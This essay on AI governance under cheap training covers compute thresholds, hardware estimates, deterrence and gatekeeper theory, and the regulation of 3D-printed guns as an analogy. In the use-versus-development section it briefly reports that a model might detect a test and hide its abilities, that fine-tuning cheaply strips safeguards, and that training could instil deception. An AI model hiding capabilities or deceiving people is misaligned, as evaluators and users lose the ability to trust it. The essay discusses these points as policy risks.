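# Regulating the use and distribution of AI, and liability for its harms, when training is too cheap to monitor

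## Why look for ways to govern AI that do not depend on compute?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware that developers need to build it. Compute means processing power, and engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Governments have mainly regulated compute by restricting exports of advanced chips and by attaching legal duties to AI models trained with more than a set number of operations. Both policies rely on the fact that a powerful model takes an enormous amount of hardware to make.

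People may one day be able to build general-purpose AI on ordinary computers. Officials could then no longer find the builders by looking for specialized chips. They would have to rely instead on deployment-side rules, which govern how an existing model is distributed, hosted, sold or used, or set liability for the harm it causes.

### Training, inference and weights

Most AI of the 2020s consists of neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a repeated process in which the developer exposes the model to a large amount of data and the weights adapt to it. Inference is running the finished model, for example when a chatbot answers a question.

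The finished weights are a computer file. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware and alter it by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as the main training run. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the file for anyone to download.

Training compute is measured in total operations (FLOP), and a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second. In a week it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰. The largest training run on public record, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. A single A100 would need about 50,000 years to perform that many, so developers use tens of thousands of chips at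 once.

### Chips as the favoured point of control

A chokepoint is a scarce input, or a concentrated intermediary, through which most of an activity must pass. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips fit this description much better than data, algorithms and finished models, which one person can copy without taking anything from another. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in one place, drawing a great deal of power. Sellers can withhold chips, which are physical objects, and officials can count them and calculate what they are capable of. A handful of firms also dominate the design of the chips, the machines that print them and the factories that make them.

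Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which AI models need closer oversight. In October 2023, a US executive order required companies to notify the government about models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

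Supporters of compute governance acknowledge its limits. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter, and note that better algorithms steadily lower the compute that a given capability requires. Sastry and colleagues list limits including algorithmic and hardware progress, evasion, and specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. They also advise governments to exclude small-scale computing, such as gaming PCs, because controlling it would threaten privacy for little gain.

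People are already evading controls on chips. *The Epoch Brief* for October (Stewart, 2026) reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The hardware is still concentrated, however. *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts 72% of the computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Smuggling weakens controls on chips, but they would fail completely if AI needed few chips.

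### The argument that one gaming PC could be enough

The most detailed case for that possibility comes from Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would resemble the human brain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (January 2023), he asked how much compute it would take to run, rather than train, artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system as good at inventing science and technology as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that the method had been widely known for about three years. He gave 75% odds that one high-end gaming PC of early 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would run such a system at human speed, and 85% odds that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 would run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

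Byrnes reasons that since brains manage human-level thought, the computation inside one is an upper bound on what such thought requires, provided that engineers find an algorithm about as good. He sizes this bound using a report by Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between nerve cells) and that each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Byrnes thinks the lower counts are better supported and narrows the range to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, and Byrnes uses 1. The top of his range is therefore 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, compared with 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the RTX 4090.

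Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ generous, since a computer could run the brain's algorithm directly without imitating its cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers in an instant, but it would take vastly longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. For this reason Byrnes would take off perhaps another factor of 100, though he says he offers no justification for that figure.

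Memory could still be a bottleneck, because a graphics card can calculate much faster than it can fetch data. Byrnes guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information. The RTX 4090 reads 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read all of that 100 times a second. In June 2024 he raised his upper limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reputedly knew thousands of books almost word for word. That much information would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes still kept his headline odds, partly because he thinks that most of what a brain knows is not in use at any given moment.

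All this concerns running an AI. He had only a short argument about training in 2023, which was that raising a person to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky had put the same ratio at several hundred million for language models. If the ratio for AGI were near 20, the hardware that could run it could also train it.

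By June 2025 Byrnes was guessing that one consumer graphics card might be enough to train an AI from scratch. He expected a new kind of AI, closer to the brain than language models are, to need a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading language model of 2022, or roughly 2 × 10²² operations. That is one five-hundredth of the EU's threshold. At the speed he had used for the RTX 4090, one card would take more than seven years to perform that many operations, so his guess depends on faster chips or further reductions in compute. In practice he expected developers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish within weeks, and he thought tens of thousands of actors around the world could do this.

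### Doubts about the estimate

Other forecasters expected human-level AI to need much more computing power. When Byrnes wrote in 2023, the median estimate of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that it would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 3,600 RTX 4090s, five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspected that some of them assumed no important improvement in algorithms. He also granted that their question defined "human-level" much less strictly than he did, and that a huge, wasteful model might meet that definition.

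A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that graphics cards would run a brain-like network inefficiently. Most of the brain's connections are silent at any moment, but the cards reach their advertised speed only on dense blocks of numbers, so they would mostly be processing zeroes. The commenter calculated that this would require closer to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and that memory traffic alone would require about 100 cards. Jacob Cannell, whose criticism Byrnes discusses, estimated that training would take around 1,000 cards, also because of memory. These are serious corrections to the claim about a single PC, but they do less to show that governing compute would work, since a mid-sized company or a university can buy 1,000 graphics cards, and a cluster of that size is small by current industry standards.

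The weightier doubt is whether anyone will find the algorithm. Byrnes treats the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as proof that one exists, because it has a fairly uniform structure and its design must be compact enough to fit in the genome. Critics of his 2025 guess replied that neuroscientists have searched for decades without finding any such core, and that the brain looks messier than a language model. They also pointed out that several rivals to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, have matched it without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale rather than cleverness has produced most of the gains. Byrnes concedes much of this. The first item on his list of ways he could be badly wrong is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. He has estimated that a new kind of AI is "probably 5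 to 25 years" away.

Research on past progress gives some support to the critics. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. From the literature, they estimated that innovations they did not test added less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models grow, above all the switch to the transformer. Someone with a single graphics card gets little of that benefit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this pattern as weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones, which is a reason for both sides to be cautious.

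By contrast, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), forecasts that the compute needed to match a capability some developer has already reached will fall about 20-fold in the next year. Its 80% interval, from 2-fold to 200-fold, is too wide to settle much. But matching a capability is easier than discovering it. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that companies use much of their development compute on experiments and on models they never release, so a competitor who learns what worked can skip most of the development compute.

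The leading AI companies spend as though they need enormous amounts of compute. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by the same author, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies would be unlikely to spend this much if they knew a cheap way to get the same result. Their spending is good evidence that nobody at the frontier has found one, but much weaker evidence that none exists. No one has yet built cheap general AI or shown that it is impossible.

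### How rising efficiency spreads old capabilities

Governments have reason to prepare rules for how AI is used and distributed even if Byrnes is wrong, because any fixed level of capability gets cheaper with time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a simple model of this. Hardware prices determine how many operations a developer's money buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. Since chips and algorithms both improve, the same money buys more performance every year.

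As training becomes more efficient, the price of a given level of performance falls and more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Every budget, including the largest, also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. Big spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability first, including dangerous ones, and others reach it later. Their lead shrinks only where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, where programs have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

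Falling prices illustrate the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019 on training GPT-2, an early language model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (Byrnes, 2026) cites a recent model that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown of the 600-fold drop: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8-fold from better data.

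Home hardware has become more useful too. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) presents software that can train or fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one mid-range gaming card, and a 32-billion-parameter model on a workstation with four RTX 4090s. These models are far smaller than frontier models, and a full training run can still be slow even when the model fits on the card. Running a trained model is much easier. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card could run open-weight models that matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, since developers of small models often tune them to do well on benchmark tests.

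The performance effect is visible among the largest developers. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat the training run of GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, 23 times a month. As a result, more and more models exceed fixed legal compute thresholds. The first model in Epoch AI's records trained with more than 10²⁶ operations appeared in February 2025, and the group projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

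Pilz and colleagues argue that governments and large developers can prepare defences in the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread. They doubt that this will work in every field, and say that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. Byrnes is more pessimistic because he doubts that the owners of the strongest systems would protect everyone else. He also argues that the cost of training may matter less than it seems. Even if only a few closely watched companies could train AGI, he expects the weights to end up on the dark web sooner or later, where many people could afford to fine-tune them. Published or stolen weights would create much the same legal problem as cheap training.

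### Where law can still act

Whether law should aim at the use of AI or at its development is a dispute of its own, but once capable models are in many hands only the later stages remain open to it. Hardware may keep some hold on scale even then, since running very many copies of a model at once could still take a great number of chips. The points at which law can act on a model that already exists are:

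- publication, when a developer releases the weights or someone leaks them;
- hosting, when a website stores the file for others to download, or a cloud company runs the model for them;
- sale, when a business charges for the model or for an app that relies on it;
- use, when a person applies the model to a purpose that the law forbids;
- harm, when a court decides who must pay for the damage.

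## How could rules on use restrain something that anyone can make?

A law on the use of AI can work by threatening to punish people who misuse a model, or by requiring businesses they depend on to refuse them service. Scholars of law and economics developed both ideas decades before the language models of the 2020s, with thieves, tax evaders and fraudulent companies in mind.

### Threatening the user

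The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Let Y be the gain from the offence, p the chance of conviction, and f the punishment converted into money. An offender who escapes keeps Y, and an offender whom a court convicts keeps Y − f, so the expected gain is Y − pf. If the person cares only about the average outcome, and would otherwise gain nothing, the threat deters when

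pf > Y

Suppose someone can make $2,000 by misusing an AI model, for example in a small fraud. The fine is $50,000, but the police catch only one offender in a hundred. The expected fine is 1% of $50,000, or $500, which leaves an expected profit of $1,500. To deter this person, legislators would have to raise the fine above $200,000, or the police would have to catch more than four offenders in a hundred.

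Raising fines can cost less than catching more offenders, because it requires no extra detectives. Becker showed that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the least costly policy would combine a tiny chance of conviction with a very large punishment. But he also cited estimates for seven serious crimes in American states, where the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the size of the punishment did. In his model, this means that offenders on balance like taking risks, so a rare but huge fine deters them less than a smaller, likelier fine with the same expected value.

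Raising a fine above what a person owns also adds no deterrence. Someone with $5,000 has no more to fear from a fine of $200,000 than from one of $50,000. Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay the damages a court could award, and the economist Steven Shavell gives this as one reason to prefer safety regulation to lawsuits. Prison can still punish people without money, but taxpayers pay for it.

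Cheap training would mainly reduce the chance of conviction. A fraudster who uses a commercial chatbot leaves an account and a payment record with the company that runs it, while one who runs a private model at home leaves neither. If many more people offend and police budgets stay the same, that chance falls further for each offender.

Copyright law went through a similar change in the 1990s. Jonathan Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, recounts that large-scale piracy used to require a business, because copying and distribution took a substantial investment. Once people had the internet, friends and strangers could do the same damage by doing one another many small favours. Congress responded in 1997 with the No Electronic Theft Act, which let prosecutors charge people who shared copyrighted work without seeking a profit. But Congress did not provide enough money to enforce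 the new law, and piracy did not fall back to its earlier level.

### Making an intermediary refuse

An app shop that sells the fraudster's tool is much easier to find than the fraudster. If the shop faces a 60% chance of the same $50,000 fine, it expects to lose $30,000, and it will drop the tool unless it expects to make more than that from sales. At $20 profit per customer, it would need 1,500 customers to cover the expected fine. To stop a popular tool, legislators would therefore have to set the fine per sale or raise it with the shop's revenue.

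The shop in this example is a gatekeeper, a third party that can block someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to serve them. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct. He was thinking of professionals such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. An accountant who refuses to approve false accounts can stop the fraud without help from the police. The best gatekeeper is visible to regulators, rich enough to pay a penalty and able to refuse service.

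Kraakman set four conditions for imposing such a duty, which Zittrain applies to the internet:

- the misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the people who commit it;
- intermediaries do not have enough reason of their own to prevent it;
- they can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whichever other suppliers they could turn to;
- legal rules can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

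Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent customers, who may lose a service or have to prove their honesty. For AI this burden could be heavy, because most abilities are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, point out that a model able to write phishing emails can also draft ordinary marketing copy. They conclude that rules become less precise the further they are applied from the actual use, since a chip maker or cloud company knows less about what a customer is doing than the business running the application.

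The cost of detection depends on how much the law requires. Kraakman distinguished among whistleblowers, who report suspicions to the authorities; bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds; and chaperones, who know a client well enough to supervise them. An online company with millions of customers can act as a bouncer fairly cheaply, but to act as a chaperone it would have to understand what each customer was doing.

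A badly designed duty can also discourage the checks it is meant to produce. In 1991 a court ruled that the online service CompuServe was not liable for an allegedly defamatory newsletter, because the judge believed the company had no reason to know its contents. In 1995 another court held a rival service, Prodigy, to the stricter standard for publishers because Prodigy screened its message boards. The judge acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by screening less. Congress overrode the ruling in 1996.

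Kraakman's third condition, reliable prevention, is the hardest to meet when anyone can make the product. Kraakman (1998) wrote in a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, that success against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily people can get around honest gatekeepers. File-sharing software gave people a way to do so. The US Supreme Court ruled against one distributor, Grokster, in 2005, but according to Zittrain the decision had no practical effect on the spread or use of such programs. The newest ones connected users directly, often with no central website for a court to shut down. Zittrain expected governments to turn to software developers instead and ask them for programs that could be altered or recalled after sale. That would do little about a model whose developer is also its only user.

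Someone who trains an AI at home may still need other people's services to do harm with it. Curl and Rozenshtein describe online marketplaces, gig-work sites and social networks as the "last major chokepoint before harm occurs", because an AI system needs such services to buy chemicals, hire a courier or reach a mass audience. They suggest that marketplaces could verify who is buying laboratory equipment and report suspicious patterns, much as banks report suspicious payments. This approach is more promising against physical harm than against harm done wholly by software, which may require little more than an internet connection.

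### Should the law aim at use or at development?

The theory of deterrence and gatekeepers does not settle a long-running argument over whether AI law should mainly govern how people use models or how developers build them. Most participants assume that governments can identify the leading developers. Cheap, hidden training would make that assumption false, which would weaken some arguments on each side much more than others.

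Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, has lobbied for rules on use. It has a commercial interest in the outcome because it invests in technology startups, which would benefit from lighter rules on building models. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the firm, Perault (2025) argues that startups cannot afford the lawyers that large companies hire to handle complicated rules. He adds that laws against fraud and civil rights violations already apply to people who use AI, just as the law punishes an attack with a hammer without regulating how hammers are made.

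The point about existing law holds however cheap training becomes, since fraud is illegal whichever model the culprit used. But whether the threat of punishment deters anyone depends on the chance of conviction, and Perault himself says that prosecutors may need more training and resources. Cheap training changes the argument about startups more. If officials cannot see who is training models, rules on training will burden only the developers who volunteer to obey them, which is a stronger objection to those rules than the cost of lawyers.

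In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), published by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, the physicist Steven Koonin argues that governments cannot verify who is developing AI. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and count uranium, but Koonin argues that training a mid-sized model on rented cloud computers looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast. Bank supervisors can enforce their rules because a bank needs a charter and access to the central bank, but an AI company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or publish its models.

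Koonin overstates this for the largest training runs of 2026, whose chips and power use are hard to hide. He is right about models that someone could train on a few graphics cards, but private use is as hard to observe as private training. Koonin considers rules on use feasible and gives examples such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis, where the user is typically an organisation with an address and a reputation to protect. His examples do not show that such rules would restrain a person running a model at home, whose conduct becomes visible only when it affects someone else.

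Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, argue that a small model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large one in a research laboratory. They compare a heavy pickup truck driving slowly through a city with small cars that teenagers are driving at 90 miles per hour. Their point would matter even more if training were cheap, because size would then be a poor guide to danger. They want developers to disclose their training data and auditors to check whether it suits the intended use, with compute as a possible trigger for closer scrutiny. This remedy would be less effective if training were cheap, because all of it requires a known developer who cooperates.

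The opposing camp holds that it is too late to act once someone is using a dangerous model. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues that even testing a model before its release is not enough. Thieves may steal a dangerous model that its developer has decided not to release. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for as little as $200. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. Janků therefore wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build, and to demand safety guarantees before development starts.

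These warnings are stronger when training is cheap, because a model's maker might skip the tests and safeguards altogether. But a government can demand guarantees in advance only from developers it knows about. A ban on building certain systems could remain in force as a criminal law, but people who broke it would be as unlikely to be convicted as people who broke a ban on misuse.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies at the frontier instead of particular models or uses. One version would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that a tendency to deceive people would arise during training, and that a customer could seldom detect it or do anything about it. The customer might even be the victim. Regulating only use therefore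 leaves a serious gap, and regulating developers would not close it if development were hidden.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also dispute that rules on use are a light burden. They say a bill that Texas considered in 2025 might have required an employer to have a written impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules on use can reach millions of harmless activities, and still could if training were cheap.

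Their own proposal depends on the number of frontier developers staying small, and they put that number at five to ten firms in the United States. They would still want to regulate the frontier if dangerous abilities spread well beyond those firms, since new risks would appear there first. But they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to govern everyone else. They consider strict limits on using and possessing powerful models, but warn that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

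Koonin, Ball and Ramakrishnan, and Curl and Rozenshtein disagree about much else, but all recommend making likely targets harder to harm, for example by securing critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks. Such defences can work even if no one can find the developer. But they take time and money, and some harms have no good defence, so law still has a role wherever it can reach a user or an intermediary.

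### Five questions for past cases

Governments have already tried to restrain printed guns, malware, hacking tools, synthetic drugs and apps that fake nude images. Five questions help to explain how those efforts fared and whether their results would carry over to AI:

- Is there a scarce complement, meaning something else that the wrongdoer needs and cannot easily make? Koonin's example is synthetic DNA. A person designing a dangerous virus may have to order it from a company, which can check the order against a list of known pathogens. He warns that AI could weaken this check by designing sequences that no list contains.
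- Are sellers concentrated? Regulators can watch a few large shops closely. If there are hundreds of small ones, a customer whom one shop refuses can go to the next.
- Is the harm visible? The police rarely catch offenders if nobody notices the offence or can trace it to a person.
- Can the culprit pay? Fines and damages have little effect on people with nothing to lose, and victims go without compensation.
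- How bad is one failure? Becker's aim was to minimise the combined cost of crime, policing and punishment, and at that minimum some offences still occur. A society can accept this for petty fraud, but not for an act that could kill millions of people.

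## Did gun laws hold once guns could be printed at home?

People have made guns since 2013 with 3D printers, which build solid objects from digital designs. Governments have tried to stop them by restricting design files, gun parts, printers, ammunition and possession of the finished weapon. Printed guns resemble cheaply trained AI in that anyone can copy the design file, the printer is a consumer product with mostly harmless uses, and the maker can work unseen at home. Laws aimed at known companies changed how those companies behaved but did not get the files off the internet. The first laws on printers have not yet taken effect.

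Most of the legal fights have been in the United States, where federal law generally lets people make guns for their own use. A gun that an individual makes without a serial number is called a privately made firearm, or often a ghost gun. Police cannot trace it through sales records, and its maker avoids the background check a licensed dealer would have to run. Many ghost guns are made from kits of factory-made parts, so figures for ghost guns include many that were not printed.

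### Restricting the files

Cody Wilson, a former law student in Texas, founded the company Defense Distributed in 2012 to widen access to guns. On 6 May 2013 he fired the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, and the next day he posted the design online. People downloaded it 100,000 times in two days, according to *The Liberator*, an article by the V&A museum in London.

On 8 May the US State Department ordered the company to take the files down. It relied on export controls, which require a licence to send technical data about weapons abroad. The department argued that posting the design on a public website amounted to exporting it, because people in other countries could download it.

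Wilson complied. He had published under his own name, so he was unlikely to escape notice, and according to the V&A, each violation could bring ten years in prison. In Becker's terms, both the chance of conviction and the punishment were high. But the order could not recall the copies that other people already had. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in 2018 that the files had remained available on many illegal file-sharing sites.

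Wilson and other gun-rights advocates sued the department for violating their rights to free speech and to bear arms. In June 2018 the government unexpectedly settled, agreeing to exempt the files from the export rules and pay the plaintiffs nearly $40,000. Wilson announced that he would republish the files on 1 August, but put some of them up several days early. On 31 July a federal judge in Washington State blocked the exemption, and Wilson had to take the files down again, after several days in which anyone could download them.

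Meanwhile, state governments had begun to act on their own. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it kept publishing gun files for the state's residents. The company removed the files from its website, and from August to November it mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead. In November New Jersey made it a crime to distribute printable gun files "by any means" to anyone in the state without a gun manufacturer's licence.

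This law applies wherever the files are stored. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, writes that a host in Texas or overseas could face charges if someone in New Jersey downloads them. In 2022 the state raised the offence from third to second degree, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. That increased the usual prison term from 3–5 years to 5–10 years.

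Defense Distributed resumed publishing online in 2020, but it now refuses visitors outside the United States and visitors in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. The law has made the company what Kraakman calls a "bouncer". Someone it refuses can still look for the same design on other websites, whose operators have much less reason to screen anyone if they hide their identities.

The company and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, also challenged New Jersey's law in court. They argued that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. In February 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the claim that all code is covered. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that a publisher must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, gets no protection.

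Another appeals court had taken a broader view in *Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 decision about encryption software. It compared source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to share ideas. Krause replied that music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She added that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the concept, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it.

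New Jersey won on narrow grounds. The court did not decide whether gun files are speech, because the company's complaint listed types of files without explaining what they did. The company had declined a lower court's offer to let it add those facts.

The plaintiffs also argued that the law was too vague, because it covers files that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun. The judges disagreed because they thought a jury could decide, as a question of fact, whether a given file could be used this way. Lawmakers can evidently define a file by its function when that function is narrow, but a general-purpose AI model can perform thousands of tasks, most of them lawful.

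The appeals court refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to decide when the First Amendment covers code, and whether the case should go back to Texas, where it began. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026, Supreme Court docket). In early December the justices had not decided whether to take the case. A ruling could affect whether courts treat an AI model's weights as speech.

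### Regulating the parts

Federal law treats one part, the frame or receiver, as if it were the whole gun. Companies exploited this by selling nearly finished frames, often in kits with the other parts. They argued that an unfinished frame was not yet a firearm, so they could sell it without a serial number or a background check.

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that applies ordinary gun law to kits and unfinished frames that a buyer can readily turn into working weapons. Sellers must put serial numbers on these products and run background checks on buyers.

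The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people often call an unfinished object by the name of the finished one, as when a friend calls his unassembled IKEA purchase a table. He discussed one kit that a novice had turned into a gun in 21 minutes. The Court decided only that the 1968 Gun Control Act allows the ATF to regulate at least some kits. It left harder cases for later and did not consider whether the rule violates the constitutional right to bear arms.

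In August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that the ATF's "ghost gun" rule was unconstitutionally vague and contradicted a historical tradition of home gunsmithing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*. But the rule still applies to most sellers. O'Connor's order protects only Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's current and future members, and only in relation to certain Defense Distributed products, according to The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*. Later that month the Justice Department was weighing an appeal, the Washington Examiner reported in *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026).

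Kit sellers are much easier to regulate than people who share files, because they have to advertise, take payments and ship products, and because a few of them dominated the market. Los Angeles sued the best-known one, Polymer80, even though a federal law shields gun makers from many lawsuits. In 2023 the company and its founders agreed to pay $5 million and to stop selling kits without serial numbers in California.

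Printing weakens this approach because a hobbyist can print the frame, the one component that federal law treats as a gun, and buy the rest without a federal background check. The kit rule may therefore have given some people a reason to switch to printing, which helps explain why state legislators turned to the printers themselves.

### Blocking the printers

In May 2026, New York passed the first law that could require companies to equip new 3D printers with software that blocks the printing of gun parts. About a third of US states already restricted guns without serial numbers, but ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) points out that those laws applied to people who make guns, not to the equipment.

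A panel of experts will first set standards for the software. The software would compare every design a user submits with a digital library of gun parts and reject any that is too similar. One method is to compare shapes, dimensions and other structural features. An engineering professor quoted by ABC News likened the idea to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photograph. The requirement will start in 2029 at the earliest, and later if the panel finds the technology is not yet feasible.

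California followed in September. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said the new law stops printed guns "at the source", according to *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026). But legislators had weakened the bill before passing it. Stevenson (2026) writes in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* that the amended version avoided the technical problems by starting with a waiting period until 1 July 2027.

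Even then, printer makers will have nothing to comply with until ASTM, a private standards organisation, publishes a technical standard for the blocking software. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) reports that ASTM had not written one when the bill became law. The law also exempts existing machines, so people who already own a printer can go on using it or sell it. ABC News cites an industry estimate that the world had more than three million 3D printers by 2026, up from about 30,000 in 2012.

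Supporters of the laws can point to companies that already sell shape-matching software. An employee of one, Physna, told ABC News that "geometric search is mature" and ready for this purpose. That may be true for finding near-copies of known designs, but a gun filter must also catch designs that people have altered to evade it, without blocking other people's work.

The filter has to block any design that resembles a gun part closely enough. If regulators set that threshold high, a small change to a gun part may get it through, but a lower threshold will make the printer refuse more tubes, brackets and handles. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) argues that reliable detection is impossible because weapon parts often have the same geometry as other parts, and gives the example of a hand drill, which looks somewhat like a pistol. *California will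 force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* (Udinmwen, 2026) warns that the technology could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components.

Even an accurate filter would make many mistakes, because gun parts are presumably a tiny share of what people print. Suppose one print job in 100,000 is a gun part, and the filter catches 99% of gun parts but wrongly blocks one harmless design in 1,000. In ten million jobs, it would block 99 of the 100 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects, or roughly 100 for every gun part. The true figures are unknown, but as long as gun parts are rare, even a low error rate would mean that most people whose jobs are blocked have done nothing wrong.

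Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told ABC News that his group supports the legislation in both states but that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere. His prediction is more credible because his group backs the laws, even though a trade group has an interest in avoiding costly requirements. A filter could still discourage a teenager who downloads a well-known design on impulse. Nobody can measure either effect until the machines are on sale.

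Central banks have had more success with a similar idea. Many colour copiers refuse to reproduce banknotes, and Adobe's image-editing program Photoshop has checked for them since the early 2000s. In one method, central banks print a pattern of small rings on their notes, and the machine only has to recognise that pattern.

This kind of control suits banknotes unusually well. The set of images to protect is small and changes only when a central bank issues a new note, and few customers have an honest reason to make a realistic copy. A counterfeiter also cannot change the picture much, because a forged note has to look real. A gun part carries no official mark and only has to work, so its maker can change how it looks. Most harmful uses of AI are more like gun parts in this respect. For example, a fraudster can reword a request to a chatbot in many ways and still get a usable phishing email.

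### Home-made guns in the crime figures

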